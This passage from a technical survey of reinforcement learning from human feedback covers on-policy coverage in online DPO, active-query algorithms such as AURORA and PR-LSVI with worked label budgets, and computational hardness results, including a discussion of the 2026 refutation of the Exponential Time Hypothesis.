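Chen and colleagues did vary the opponent in a separate test using iterative DPO. They drew either both responses from the latest policy or one from the latest policy and one from the initial model. After three iterations, the first method's policy beat the initial model 91.2% of the time and the second's 89.4%. Their average rewards differed more, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The printed table swaps these two rewards, but the main results give −0.02 for the first method.) This fits the theory, in which a policy can beat a weak opponent nearly every time and still have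 much room to improve.

### Which pairs an optimistic learner should compare

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that the exponential dependence in VPO and XPO can actually occur, and traced it to the pairs that these algorithms compare.

The example for VPO has one good response with reward 1 and two bad ones with reward 0. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, so coverage is excellent. The calibration policy mostly gives the good response. VPO's bonus then favours the bad responses, because their advantage over the good one is uncertain. VPO draws both responses from its current policy, so it keeps comparing the bad responses with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 16%, the gap on J stays above one half for ½e^(R/β) rounds, or about 11,000 for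 R = 1 and β = 0.1. The proof requires the calibration policy to give the good response more than half the time, so it doesn't cover the natural choice of calibrating with the uniform reference policy.

Drawing one response from the reference policy, as XPO does, works in this example but fails in another. Suppose the rewards are 0, 10 and 8, and the reference policy almost always gives the first response. The other two beat it nearly every time, so the learner can't tell which of them is better. If the reference policy gives each of those two less than once in 11,000 draws, the learner can remain at least 0.01 short of the optimum for about 11,000 rounds. The proof guarantees this outcome only with probability 1/64, but the number of rounds grows as e^R.

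Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and recalibrate the bonus in every round. As in SE-POPO, the opponent improves along with the learner. For a single prompt with A possible responses, the regret on J is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and depends only polynomially on A and R. The exponent is close to 1/2 for small β and reaches 2/3 at β = 1. They conjecture that removing the exponential factors unavoidably worsens the dependence on T to some degree.

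The starting model, called the reference policy, must roughly agree with people's preferences. When people strongly prefer one response to another, it may favour the worse one by a factor of at most k. The regret grows as k^β, which is only a factor of 2 for k = 1,000 and β = 0.1. The work is purely theoretical, and its bound is polynomial in the number of possible responses, which makes it of no use for text, where that number is enormous.

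### How on-policy data improve their own coverage

Engineers often find that online DPO clearly beats offline DPO even without a bonus. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* by tracking coverage during training. They study contextual bandits with a class of policies for which log(π/π_ref) is linear in d features, up to normalisation, and assume that this class contains the best penalised policy.

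Let r be the distance between the current policy's weights and those of the best penalised policy. Let C(r) measure how poorly a policy at that distance might cover the best one, based on how much their features vary. C(r) is at most e^(2r). After a batch of n labelled pairs from the current policy, the new squared distance is at most of order C(r)/n. As the policy gets closer to the best one, its coverage improves, so a batch of the same size gives a more accurate estimate.

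Suppose C(r) = e^(2r), the starting distance is 3, and the first batch reduces the bound on the distance to 2. Four more batches of the same size, each from the latest policy, reduce it to 0.74, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11. If all five batches came from the starting policy, the bound would be 0.89, and reaching 0.11 would take over 300 batches. But if the first batch were less than half as large, the bound would not fall below 3, so the process could not start.

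In their theorem, online DPO brings the distance down to ε with a total of about

max(W²/ε², C · log(W/ε))

labelled pairs, where W bounds the initial distance and C = C(W). On the hardest problems, any method that uses only comparisons from the starting policy needs at least order C/ε². With C = 10,000, W = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 39,000 pairs online and a million offline, ignoring constants and other factors.

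This is consistent with the failure of online DPO in the two-output example. Each batch must contain at least order C pairs, and C can be exponential in W, so the starting model must already cover the target well enough to keep the batch size practical. Improving coverage speeds up learning once the policy produces useful outputs, but it doesn't help the policy find the first ones. The comparison also assumes that βW, which reflects the range of the rewards, stays bounded. Otherwise the required batch size grows by a factor of e^(4βW), which is another effect of the flat logistic curve.

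The theory suggests collecting labels in batches of unequal size. The first batch has to be large because coverage is poor, and the last because the final estimate must be precise. Under a slightly stronger condition on C(r), the batches in between can shrink so quickly that they add little to the total number of labels.

Kim and colleagues also remove the dependence on starting coverage by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, calculated before training, that tests every feature well. Two rounds with order dW²/ε² pairs are then enough, under a different measure of distance. This is impractical for text because calculating the distribution involves every prompt and every possible response.

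Their experiments used reward models as labellers and other language models as final judges, with no human labels. For general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three passes over a fixed dataset brought it to 41.3%, while three online iterations raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. For summarising Reddit posts, online DPO improved steadily over five iterations, while offline DPO levelled off or got worse after its first pass.

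Both methods in the summarisation experiment had the same amount of training, but online DPO used five times as many labels. It received a new label for every prompt in each of the five iterations, while the offline method reused the labels from the first iteration. The experiment therefore does not show how many labels online DPO would save at equal quality.

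## Asking people fewer questions

In most of the online algorithms above, a person compares a pair in every round, even when earlier labels already settle the answer. A learner can save labels by skipping such questions or by choosing pairs whose labels carry more information. In theory, the number of human queries can stay fixed while the number of trajectories keeps growing. In experiments on language models, the savings have ranged from none to more than tenfold.

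### Asking only when past labels leave doubt

Once a learner has worked out the weights of a linear reward, it can score the next million trajectories without help.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for MDPs, the preference-to-reward interface. It sits between people and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that expects numerical rewards. The method assumes a known link function whose slope is at least 1/κ, and a known class of reward functions that contains the true one. The interface first runs a random policy to get a trajectory τ₀, which serves as the opponent in every later comparison. It also keeps a set of candidate reward functions, at first the whole class. When the learning algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface takes these steps:

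1. It computes the difference r(τ) − r(τ₀) under every candidate r.
2. If all the candidates agree on this difference to within a small tolerance, it returns the difference and asks nobody.
3. If they disagree, people compare τ with τ₀ many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference through the link function, and returns that.
4. It then drops every candidate whose predictions miss the differences measured so far by too much in total.

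Every returned reward is relative to τ₀. This shifts all the rewards by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

The learning algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with the true rewards. The number of human queries is at most of order

d²κ² / g²,

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, and g is the largest error in the rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate while still reaching a suboptimality gap of ε. People get a question only when the candidates disagree about a trajectory, and the eluder dimension limits such disagreements to about d. Each one takes about dκ²/g² comparisons, because the errors of all d measurements together have to stay within the tolerance in step 4.

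The formula does not include the size of the environment, although the size can affect g. Some algorithms for complex environments work only if the errors in the rewards are very small, which raises the number of queries.

For a tabular MDP with 1,000 state-action pairs and episodes of 10 steps, the tabular algorithm that Wang and colleagues use needs on the order of 100 million episodes to reach ε = 0.1. It tolerates reward errors of order ε/H, or 0.01. If people compare single steps, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, κ is 5.1. If the reward is also linear in five features, the interface needs about 6.5 million queries to meet that tolerance, ignoring constants. Ten times as many states would require ten times as many episodes but the same number of queries.

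In these queries, people compare each of only about five steps with the same reference step about 1.3 million times. The theorem requires independent noise in every answer, so in practice the labels would have to come from a great many people who share one reward function.

The saving disappears when the reward is as complex as the environment. If each of the 1,000 state-action pairs can have any reward, d is about 1,000 and the bound rises to 260 billion queries, or 2,600 per episode. Much of that is due to inefficiency in the method, since measuring each of the 1,000 rewards separately to the same accuracy would take roughly 260 million labels, though this is still more than one per episode.

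Wang and colleagues say the excess arises because the interface treats the learning algorithm as a black box. They also give a second algorithm, P-OMLE, that chooses its policies optimistically and learns directly from the comparisons. In each round, people compare a trajectory from the current policy with a fixed trajectory. For this kind of learner, the query bound grows linearly with d, compared with d³ for the interface. But P-OMLE needs a comparison in every round, so the number of queries again depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

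### Gathering trajectories first

With the interface, training has to stop and wait for people each time the candidates disagree. Other designs explore first and query people only afterwards.

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2022) describes a learner that first explores the environment without any reward, then asks a human teacher about the rewards of a few selected state-action pairs, one at a time rather than in comparisons. The number of questions is of order Hd², where d measures the complexity of the reward class, and it hardly depends on the target accuracy. This is possible only if the teacher's answers are clearly more reliable than coin tosses, which isn't the case when people compare two nearly equal outputs.

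In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the learner also explores before it requests labels, but people compare whole trajectories. For a reward linear in d features, the learner uses its model of the environment to predict the average features of each policy's trajectories. It then picks pairs of policies whose average features differ most in the directions that earlier pairs covered least, and runs each policy to collect a trajectory. After people compare the trajectories in each pair, the learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy in its model.

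Statisticians call this experimental design. The learner can plan all its questions before it gets any answers, because in a linear model the direction that a comparison tests depends only on the features. The answers affect how steep the link is at each pair, but the theorem covers this with the worst-case constant κ. The number of comparisons is of order κ²d²/ε², leaving out the bounds on the rewards.

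Wang and colleagues object that exploring before any labels arrive can take many more trajectories, because the learner has to prepare for every reward function in the class, including those that a few early labels would have ruled out. Collecting more trajectories in order to ask fewer questions is usually worthwhile for a simulated robot, but it can be a bad choice for a physical robot that wears out.

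*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du and colleagues, 2024) works in phases instead. The learner gathers trajectories from a growing collection of exploratory policies, obtains comparisons, and then improves its policy by gradient steps, which brings the method closer to PPO. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also reject designs that need a person in every round. Like the interface, their method calls an existing reinforcement learning algorithm as a subroutine, so progress on ordinary reinforcement learning carries over to RLHF.

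Text generation has no unknown dynamics, so the exploration phase consists of sampling many candidate responses. The difficult part is deciding which of them people should compare.

### The price of low regret

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023), proved a lower bound on the number of queries a learner needs to keep its regret low. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a prompt, picks two responses and decides whether to ask a person to compare them. If the number of possible responses is fixed and the learner's regret is at most of order T^(1−b) on every problem, then it makes at least order T^(2b) queries on some problem. Here b cannot exceed 1/2, because no learner can guarantee regret below order √T.

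For T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the trade-off is as follows.

| b | Regret | Average loss per round | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

In every row, the number of queries is 1/ε², where ε is the average loss per round. If the rewards of two responses differ by slightly more than ε, a learner that gives the worse one in most rounds has too high an average loss, so it has to find out which is better. That takes about 1/ε² labels, and rounds without a label don't help because the learner finds out about people's preferences only from labels. Cutting the average loss to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many labels. If the target ε stays fixed, the learner can stop asking after about 1/ε² labels, however many rounds follow.

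The omitted constants are large. With two possible responses and a million rounds, the constants in the proof guarantee at most about 140 queries for b = 1/2. For b = 1/4, the proof would need two responses whose rewards differ by 1.8, which is impossible because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem describes growth for large T, so the table is not suitable as a labelling budget.

With a single prompt and a few responses, a crude strategy achieves the trade-off for b up to 1/3. People compare responses in each of the first T^(2b) rounds, and the learner then always gives the response that won. For b = 1/4, the first 1,000 rounds add at most about 1,000 to the regret, and the rest add about 32,000. For b = 1/2, the same strategy would need comparisons in every round, and giving every response equally often would produce regret far above 1,000. The learner must therefore phase out bad responses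 while it is still collecting labels. Wu and Sun's randomised algorithm achieves the trade-off for linear MDPs in polynomial time.

### When one answer is clearly best

The lower bound comes from hard problems in which responses are nearly tied. When the best response to every prompt beats all the others by at least some gap Δ, far fewer labels can be enough. Sekhari and colleagues designed an algorithm, AURORA, that exploits such a gap without knowing its size.

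Like the interface, AURORA keeps every function that fits the past labels well enough. For each new prompt, it lists the responses that are best according to at least one of these functions. If the list contains a single response, AURORA gives that response and requests no label, even if the functions score poor responses differently. Otherwise, a person compares two responses from the list. AURORA can therefore sometimes stop requesting labels sooner than the interface.

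The gap limits the number of questions. Suppose the list contains the truly best response and a rival. Then some function that still fits the labels ranks the rival at least as high as the best response. The true function puts the best response ahead by at least Δ, so the two functions differ by at least Δ on this pair. If the eluder dimension is d and AURORA allows a total squared error of L, a difference this large can occur on a labelled pair at most about Ld/Δ² times. After that, every list has only one entry.

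The complete theorem also has to account for the random choice of pairs. With A possible responses, and up to logarithmic factors, it guarantees

regret of order min(√(ATL), A²L²d/Δ) and queries of order min(T, A³L³d²/Δ²).

If the gap is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the second query bound is a hundred times smaller. The first regret bound holds even without a gap, because AURORA changes how it picks pairs. At first, it picks them at random from the list. Once its estimate of the accumulated regret reaches order √T, it favours responses with higher estimated rewards.

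The dependence on the gap is the best possible. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any learner whose regret eventually grows more slowly than every power of T needs at least order A/Δ² queries on some problem with gap Δ. The other factors leave more room for improvement. For a linear link, a million rounds and 95% confidence, the paper's formula makes L at least about 2,470. AURORA then can't rule out any function until it has collected more than 600 labels, even one whose predictions are as wrong as possible.

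For text, the assumption of a gap on every prompt is a more serious problem. Sekhari and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where some prompts have gaps below ε, but n such rounds add a term of order n²L/A to the query bound. Even without the factor L/A, this term exceeds T once n passes √T. When T is a million, √T is only 1,000, and probably far more than one prompt in a thousand has two almost equally good answers. AURORA can keep requesting comparisons on these near-ties, although the wrong choice would do almost no harm. The interface's tolerance avoids such queries, because the policy only has to be within ε of the best one.

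For rewards linear in d features, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes the dependence on the number of responses. Its algorithm has regret of order d²/Δ and makes about d²/Δ² queries. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses experimental design to choose which pairs to label, and its guarantee on the number of labels adapts to the difficulty of the problem. According to the paper, earlier approaches mostly gave worst-case guarantees.

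Sekhari and colleagues also extend AURORA to tasks with H steps. They run one copy of the algorithm for each step, and an expert compares two actions by how well the expert would do after each. Both bounds grow by a factor of H. The learner can outperform the expert, because someone who can recognise the better of two actions may not always take the best one. If the best action improves on the expert's own choice by at least some fixed amount at every step, the learner's average reward eventually exceeds the expert's by at least H times that amount.

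### Savings measured on language models

Ji and colleagues also built ADPO, a practical version of their method for language models. It requests a label for a pair of responses only when the model's prediction of which one people would prefer is uncertain. For the other pairs, it trains on the prediction itself. Three papers from 2026 test other selection rules: *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues), *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues) and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues).

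| Study | Result | Baseline | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Similar quality with about half the labels | DPO with a label for every pair | GPT-4 |
| Asghari and colleagues | Fewer than 20,000 labels match 200,000 | Offline RLHF | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Similar or better quality with as little as a sixth of the data | Fixed rules for choosing pairs | A large language model |
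| Oh and colleagues | No meaningful gain in win rate | Random pairs, same number of labels | Reward models and GPT-5 models |

None of these experiments asked people for new labels. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also reports higher accuracy when the number of queries is tightly limited, but leaves training a policy with human raters to future work.

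Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, selected pairs by measuring disagreement among predictions. For each prompt, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters wrote 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. A reward model with an ensemble of 100 small networks made 100 predictions of the choice probability for each pair, and the learner requested a label for the pair whose predictions varied most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a pair whose label would add almost no information, and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

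The choice of pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The offline baseline collected all its labels on responses from the initial model, whereas the new method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. The team also added a small constant to the training signal, which prevented the performance collapse it saw with earlier online methods. The team's own online variant is a better baseline for the selection rule, because it made the same kinds of updates but compared two of the 16 responses at random. Active selection beat this variant too, but by less than it beat offline RLHF.

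The simulated labels also suited the method, because they followed the Bradley-Terry model it uses exactly and came from the same simulator that determined the final win rates. The team projects that a million labels would match the results of 1,000 times as many offline labels, but this extrapolates the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion.

Melikidze and colleagues used a much more varied set of responses, written by 30 open-weight models from 12 families. They used an ensemble to estimate each response's reward and the uncertainty in that estimate. Their two new selection rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Overall, these rules did better than standard duelling-bandit methods, including one that selects pairs only by uncertainty.

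This result seems to conflict with the earlier calculation that a label reveals little about the size of a large reward gap. Much of the difference arises because Melikidze and colleagues wanted the labels for building a good training set, and a clearly good answer next to a clearly bad one can be useful for training even if the label is easy to predict. One of their baselines applies this idea without any labels. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and assumes that the larger model's response is better. This baseline worked well only for fine-tuning with DPO.

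Oh and colleagues compared active and random selection in online DPO, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their active method first picks prompts for which the model's responses have high entropy, meaning that its probability is spread over many possible responses. It then picks the pairs of responses to these prompts that differ most in the reward DPO implies. With a strong open reward model as the judge, a small Qwen model won roughly 50–60% of comparisons against its starting version under either method. With GPT-5 mini as the judge in training for harmlessness, random selection gave higher win rates, but active selection better preserved scores on general benchmarks.

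Active selection helped most clearly by stabilizing Gemma-2B, the most fragile model. In training for harmlessness with a safety reward model as the judge, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average benchmark score by 9.6 points (standard deviation 15.9) because some runs collapsed. Active selection left the score almost unchanged (+0.1, standard deviation 0.4). The effect was much smaller for the other models, and active selection did not raise win rates.

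Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are hard to beat because a pretrained model's own responses already provide a useful training signal. The selection rule may also explain the result, because it favors pairs with a large difference in implied reward, and the model is confident about those pairs. The rule of Asghari and colleagues instead selects pairs on which the ensemble disagrees. Responses from one small model also probably differ less than responses from 30 models, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against the reward-difference rule than against active selection in general.

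Selection also takes computing time. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, a cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long with active selection as with random pairs. That is hard to justify when a model supplies the labels within seconds. If a person needs two minutes for each pair, a slower cycle could be worthwhile, but only if the selection rule reduces the number of pairs needed.

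## Which of these algorithms can be run

Several of the algorithms with the best guarantees on labels cannot be run even in a small environment. Planning in an ordinary MDP takes little computation because dynamic programming can work backwards from the last step. It finds the best last action in every state, then the best second-to-last action given the value of the next state, and so on. With 25 states, four actions and ten steps, this takes about 25,000 multiplications, although there are about 10¹⁵ ways to assign an action to each state. The method works because the reward is a sum over steps, so the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Algorithms that explore with comparisons often lose this property.

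### Searches that dynamic programming cannot do

Wu and Sun trace the problem to two features of the feedback. One is that each label applies to whole trajectories. If a two-step trajectory has a total reward of 1, the steps could have earned 1 and 0, or 0.5 each. Learners therefore tend to measure uncertainty over whole trajectories. An optimistic learner adds a bonus to trajectories whose features past comparisons have rarely tested, and this bonus is not a sum over steps even when the true reward is.

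Suppose an agent goes left or right twice, and the first move does not affect the state it is in for the second. There is one feature, to which each left adds 1 and each right adds −1. The bonus is the size of the total, because a large negative total is as informative as a large positive one. Two lefts or two rights then get a bonus of 2, and a mixed trajectory gets 0. The best second move is left after a left and right after a right. Dynamic programming has to settle the second move before it considers the first, and here it can't. One could treat the whole history as the state, but with two actions and 50 steps there are about 10¹⁵ histories. (In this example the running total would be enough, but with many features nearly every history has its own total.)

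The other difficulty is that a comparison involves two policies. The learner in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, looks for the two policies whose average features differ most, after rescaling the features by how well earlier pairs cover them. For a single direction in feature space, two runs of dynamic programming are enough, one to find the policy that goes furthest in that direction and one to find the policy that goes furthest the other way. But the distance between two policies is their largest difference over all directions, and the number of directions to check for a close approximation grows exponentially with the number of features d. Checking just the d coordinate axes finds a pair whose distance is within a factor √d of the maximum. With known dynamics, a crude version of the search is therefore feasible, though it probably requires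 more labels.

Some algorithms also keep a list of every policy that might still be the best, starting with all 10¹⁵, and delete policies as evidence comes in. Keeping a set of reward functions is less of a problem. For linear rewards, the preference-to-reward interface can store its candidates as an ellipsoid, and finding their largest disagreement about a given trajectory is a routine calculation. The computation becomes hard when a learner has to search over policies and reward functions together, as P-OMLE does, because this brings back a bonus like the one in the example. Greedy sampling under a KL penalty avoids this search, but its bounds contain an exponential factor.

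### Random noise in place of a bonus

Wu and Sun's 2023 algorithm, PR-LSVI, explores by adding random noise to its estimates. In the left-right example, it would draw a random weight w and plan as if each left earned w and each right earned −w. This reward is a sum over steps, so dynamic programming can maximize it. A positive w leads to two lefts and a negative w to two rights, which are the trajectories with the largest bonus.

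The algorithm is for linear MDPs with d features and a finite number of actions. Each round has five steps:

1. It fits the reward weights to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to these weights, with more noise in directions that past comparisons have tested less.
3. It plans backwards from the last step. At each step, it predicts the value of what follows by least squares on past trajectories, and adds noise to that prediction as well. If a state and action have very unfamiliar features, it uses the most that the remaining steps could earn instead.
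4. It runs the resulting policy and the previous round's policy once each.
5. It draws random pairs of reward models from the distribution in step 2 and measures how much they disagree, on average, about the difference in reward between the two trajectories. It asks a person to compare them only if the disagreement exceeds a threshold ε.

With linear rewards, the average disagreement in step 5 is about 1.13σ√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x is the difference between the two trajectories' features, σ is the scale of the noise, and Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all labelled pairs. Suppose there is one feature, x is always 1 and σ is 1. After n labels the disagreement is 1.13/√(n + 1), so the queries stop after 127 labels for ε = 0.1 and after about 12,700 for ε = 0.01.

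The previous policy is a useful opponent because two trajectories from the current policy would become nearly identical as that policy became more deterministic, and comparing them would provide little information. The opponent's regret is also the learner's own regret from the previous round, so including it only doubles the total. The proof also requires an opponent that does not depend on the current round's noise. Li and Yan later made a similar choice for bandits.

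With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, PR-LSVI guarantees

regret of order εT√d + √T · d³H^(5/2)γ + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³ and queries of order d⁴γ⁴/ε²

over T rounds of two episodes each. Here γ = √(κ + B²), where κ comes from the slope of the link function and B bounds the size of the reward weights. The first regret term is the price of the skipped questions. With ε = T^(−b), the two bounds match the trade-off that Sekhari and colleagues proved unavoidable, as far as T is concerned.

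The powers of d and H make the bounds large even in a small problem. With d = 10 features, H = 10 steps, B = 1 and total reward per trajectory between 0 and 1, κ is 5.1 under the logistic link. For ε = 0.1, the query bound is about 37 million. The last regret term is about 1.5 × 10¹⁵, which is the most that two policies could lose in 750 trillion rounds. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose.

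PR-LSVI's computation is far more manageable. The fit in step 1 is a concave problem under the logistic link, though not under every link, and the other steps take polynomial time. With a million past rounds in memory, ten features, ten steps and four actions, one round takes roughly four billion operations, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer. PR-LSVI can therefore run on small problems, but its guarantee is too weak for predicting how well it would do on them.

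### Thompson sampling and its missing step

Wu and Sun propose a second algorithm, PbTS, for nonlinear rewards and dynamics, based on Thompson sampling. It starts with a prior probability distribution over reward functions and dynamics, and updates it to a posterior as data arrive. In each round it draws one reward function and one model of the dynamics from the posterior, computes the best policy for that pair, and runs that policy alongside the previous one. The query rule is the same as before, with reward functions drawn from the posterior.

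Its query bound is of order κ²d²/ε² when the reward is linear, because the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the size of the reward class are then both about d. In the example above, that is about 260,000 queries instead of 37 million. But this guarantee is an average over problems drawn from the prior, so a learner with a badly chosen prior could do much worse. PR-LSVI's guarantee holds for every linear MDP.

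Wu and Sun assume an oracle that can sample exactly from the posterior. Nobody has such a procedure for a large neural network. Earlier work on Thompson sampling approximated the posterior by bootstrapping, which trains several models on resampled data, and did well on common reinforcement learning benchmarks. Asghari and colleagues selected pairs using an ensemble of 100 small networks, which plays a similar role. Wu and Sun's theorem does not cover either approximation.

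PbTS also assumes that one can compute the best policy for the sampled reward and dynamics. Dynamic programming does this quickly in a small MDP, as long as the reward is a sum over steps. The regret bound would still hold for rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, but the planning problem would then be as hard as in the left-right example.

### Comparing actions without fitting a reward

A learner can also do without a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) gives an algorithm for tabular MDPs, called BSAD, that does this. It starts at the last step and, in each state, runs a duelling bandit over the actions until one is clearly best. It then moves back one step, tries each action there followed by the actions it has already chosen, and again has people compare the results. This is dynamic programming with comparisons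 in place of values, and the learner only has to store win counts.

People compare batches of M trajectories and report, without noise, which batch has the higher average reward. Batches are necessary because, by the earlier lemma, noiseless comparisons of single outcomes can fail to reveal the best action. Suppose one action always earns 1, and another earns 10 a tenth of the time and 0.9 otherwise. The second action averages 1.81 but loses 90% of single comparisons. In batches of 20, it wins whenever at least one of its trajectories earns 10, which happens 88% of the time. The earlier algorithm of Xu and colleagues, which also uses no reward model, instead requires the best action to win direct comparisons with every other action.

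BSAD finds the exact best policy with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of episodes of order

H³MSA³ log(1/δ) / (Δp)²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Δ is the smallest margin above 50% by which a best action wins a batch comparison. For each state, take the chance of reaching it under the policy that reaches it most often; p is the smallest of these chances. With five steps, 25 states, four actions, M = 20, Δ = 0.38, p = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 8 billion episodes, ignoring constants. There is at most one query for every 40 episodes, but the person has to watch all 40 trajectories to answer it.

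### Hardness inherited from ordinary reinforcement learning

If one algorithm takes too much computation to run, a better-designed one may still be practical. A hardness result is stronger because it rules out every efficient algorithm for a class of problems, usually under some unproved assumption.

Computational hardness results for ordinary reinforcement learning also apply to RLHF. A learner that observes numerical rewards can simulate comparisons by running two trajectories, adding up the rewards of each and tossing a coin with the bias given by the link function. (If the rewards are random, this is still exact for a linear link.) An efficient algorithm for learning from comparisons would therefore also solve the problem with numerical rewards. When no reward function fits the preferences, the learner must compute an equilibrium, which is a separate problem.

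*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) studies MDPs with deterministic transitions and two or three actions, in which the best total reward obtainable from each state, and from each action in it, is linear in d known features. A learner can solve these problems with polynomially many samples in d. But unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the best in time polynomial in d. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers one can check quickly given a proposed solution. RP contains those that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly, with errors only when the true answer is yes. Most theorists believe the two classes differ.

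The proof turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into an MDP. Each clause in 3-SAT lists three variables or their negations, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one entry in every clause true. Each state of the MDP is an assignment and a clause that it violates. The three actions flip the three variables in that clause. At least one of these variables must have the wrong value, so at least one action moves closer to the solution. Reaching the solution earns a large reward, so a learner that finds a good policy has solved the puzzle. With v variables there are 2^v assignments but far fewer features.

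The proof separates only polynomial from non-polynomial time. If an algorithm solved the three-action problem in time d², the reduction would solve a 3-SAT formula with at most one solution in time of order v⁸⁰.

This is consistent with the polynomial running time of PR-LSVI, which assumes a linear MDP. In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities themselves are linear in the features, which is a much stronger assumption than linear optimal values.

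### Results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Other hardness results assumed more than NP ≠ RP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), apart from a polynomial factor, according to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it. Both algorithms are deterministic, so they also refute the randomised version of the hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning papers used.

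The result of Kane and colleagues on polynomial time is still supported, because the new algorithms for 3-SAT are far from polynomial and P versus NP is still open, as Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes. Two other results have lost their support because they relied on the randomised hypothesis. One is a second theorem of Kane and colleagues, which ruled out any algorithm with running time d^O(log d/log log d). The other is a lower bound exponential in the number of features and the length of an episode, which Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) proved in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*.

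The lower bounds may still be true. The reductions remain valid, and the refutation does not provide a faster reinforcement learning algorithm. In the 2022 paper, an algorithm as fast as the one ruled out would solve 3-SAT formulas with at most one solution in time 2^O(v/log v), which is faster than OpenAI's new method. One could assume that this is impossible, but that would be a new hypothesis that has been tested less.

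Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose a weaker hypothesis, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−a)) for any constant a > 0. Many old lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis in a slightly weaker form. It doesn't directly restore the second theorem of 2022, because 2^(v/log v) is larger than 2^(v^(1−a)) for large v, but a different choice of parameters in the reduction might.

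The refutation has no effect on practical running times. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and that no computer could store an input that large.

### How the base model limits running time

For language models, the starting model helps the learner a great deal because it already produces sensible text. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) ask how much the running time depends on this model in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They study contextual bandits with numerical rewards and a KL penalty, for policies whose log(π/π_ref) is linear in d features, up to normalisation. Their main algorithm also extends to comparisons. They count the responses that receive a reward separately from the responses that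 the learner draws from a model. The number of responses drawn is a lower limit on running time.

Let C be the largest ratio of the best penalised policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. With rewards in a range of 1, they prove that on some problems a learner must either obtain rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw at least on the order of

min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2))

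responses. With β = 0.05 and 10,000 features, this is C itself unless C exceeds about 22,000. The proof hides one good response among a huge number of others. The learner can try policies with different weights, but in a space with many features it would almost never guess a policy that produces the good response. Otherwise it has to sample from the reference policy until the response turns up, which takes about C draws.

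This lower bound is on the number of samples and holds without an assumption such as NP ≠ RP. It also means that although XPO needs fewer labels, it doesn't need less computation in problems like this one.

A second algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly achieves both goals. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and requests rewards only for pairs that test a poorly covered combination of features. Only a limited number of pairs qualify, however many it draws. It then repeatedly fits a reward model and explores with a policy that favours high fitted rewards but ignores the fitted reward where the chosen pairs leave too much uncertainty. To sample from this policy, it draws responses from the reference policy and randomly rejects all but about one in C.

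For rewards in a range of R and up to logarithmic factors, SpannerSampling brings the gap on J down to ε with

rewards of order R²d²/(β · min(ε, β)) and draws of order C · (R²/β²) · (number of rewards)².

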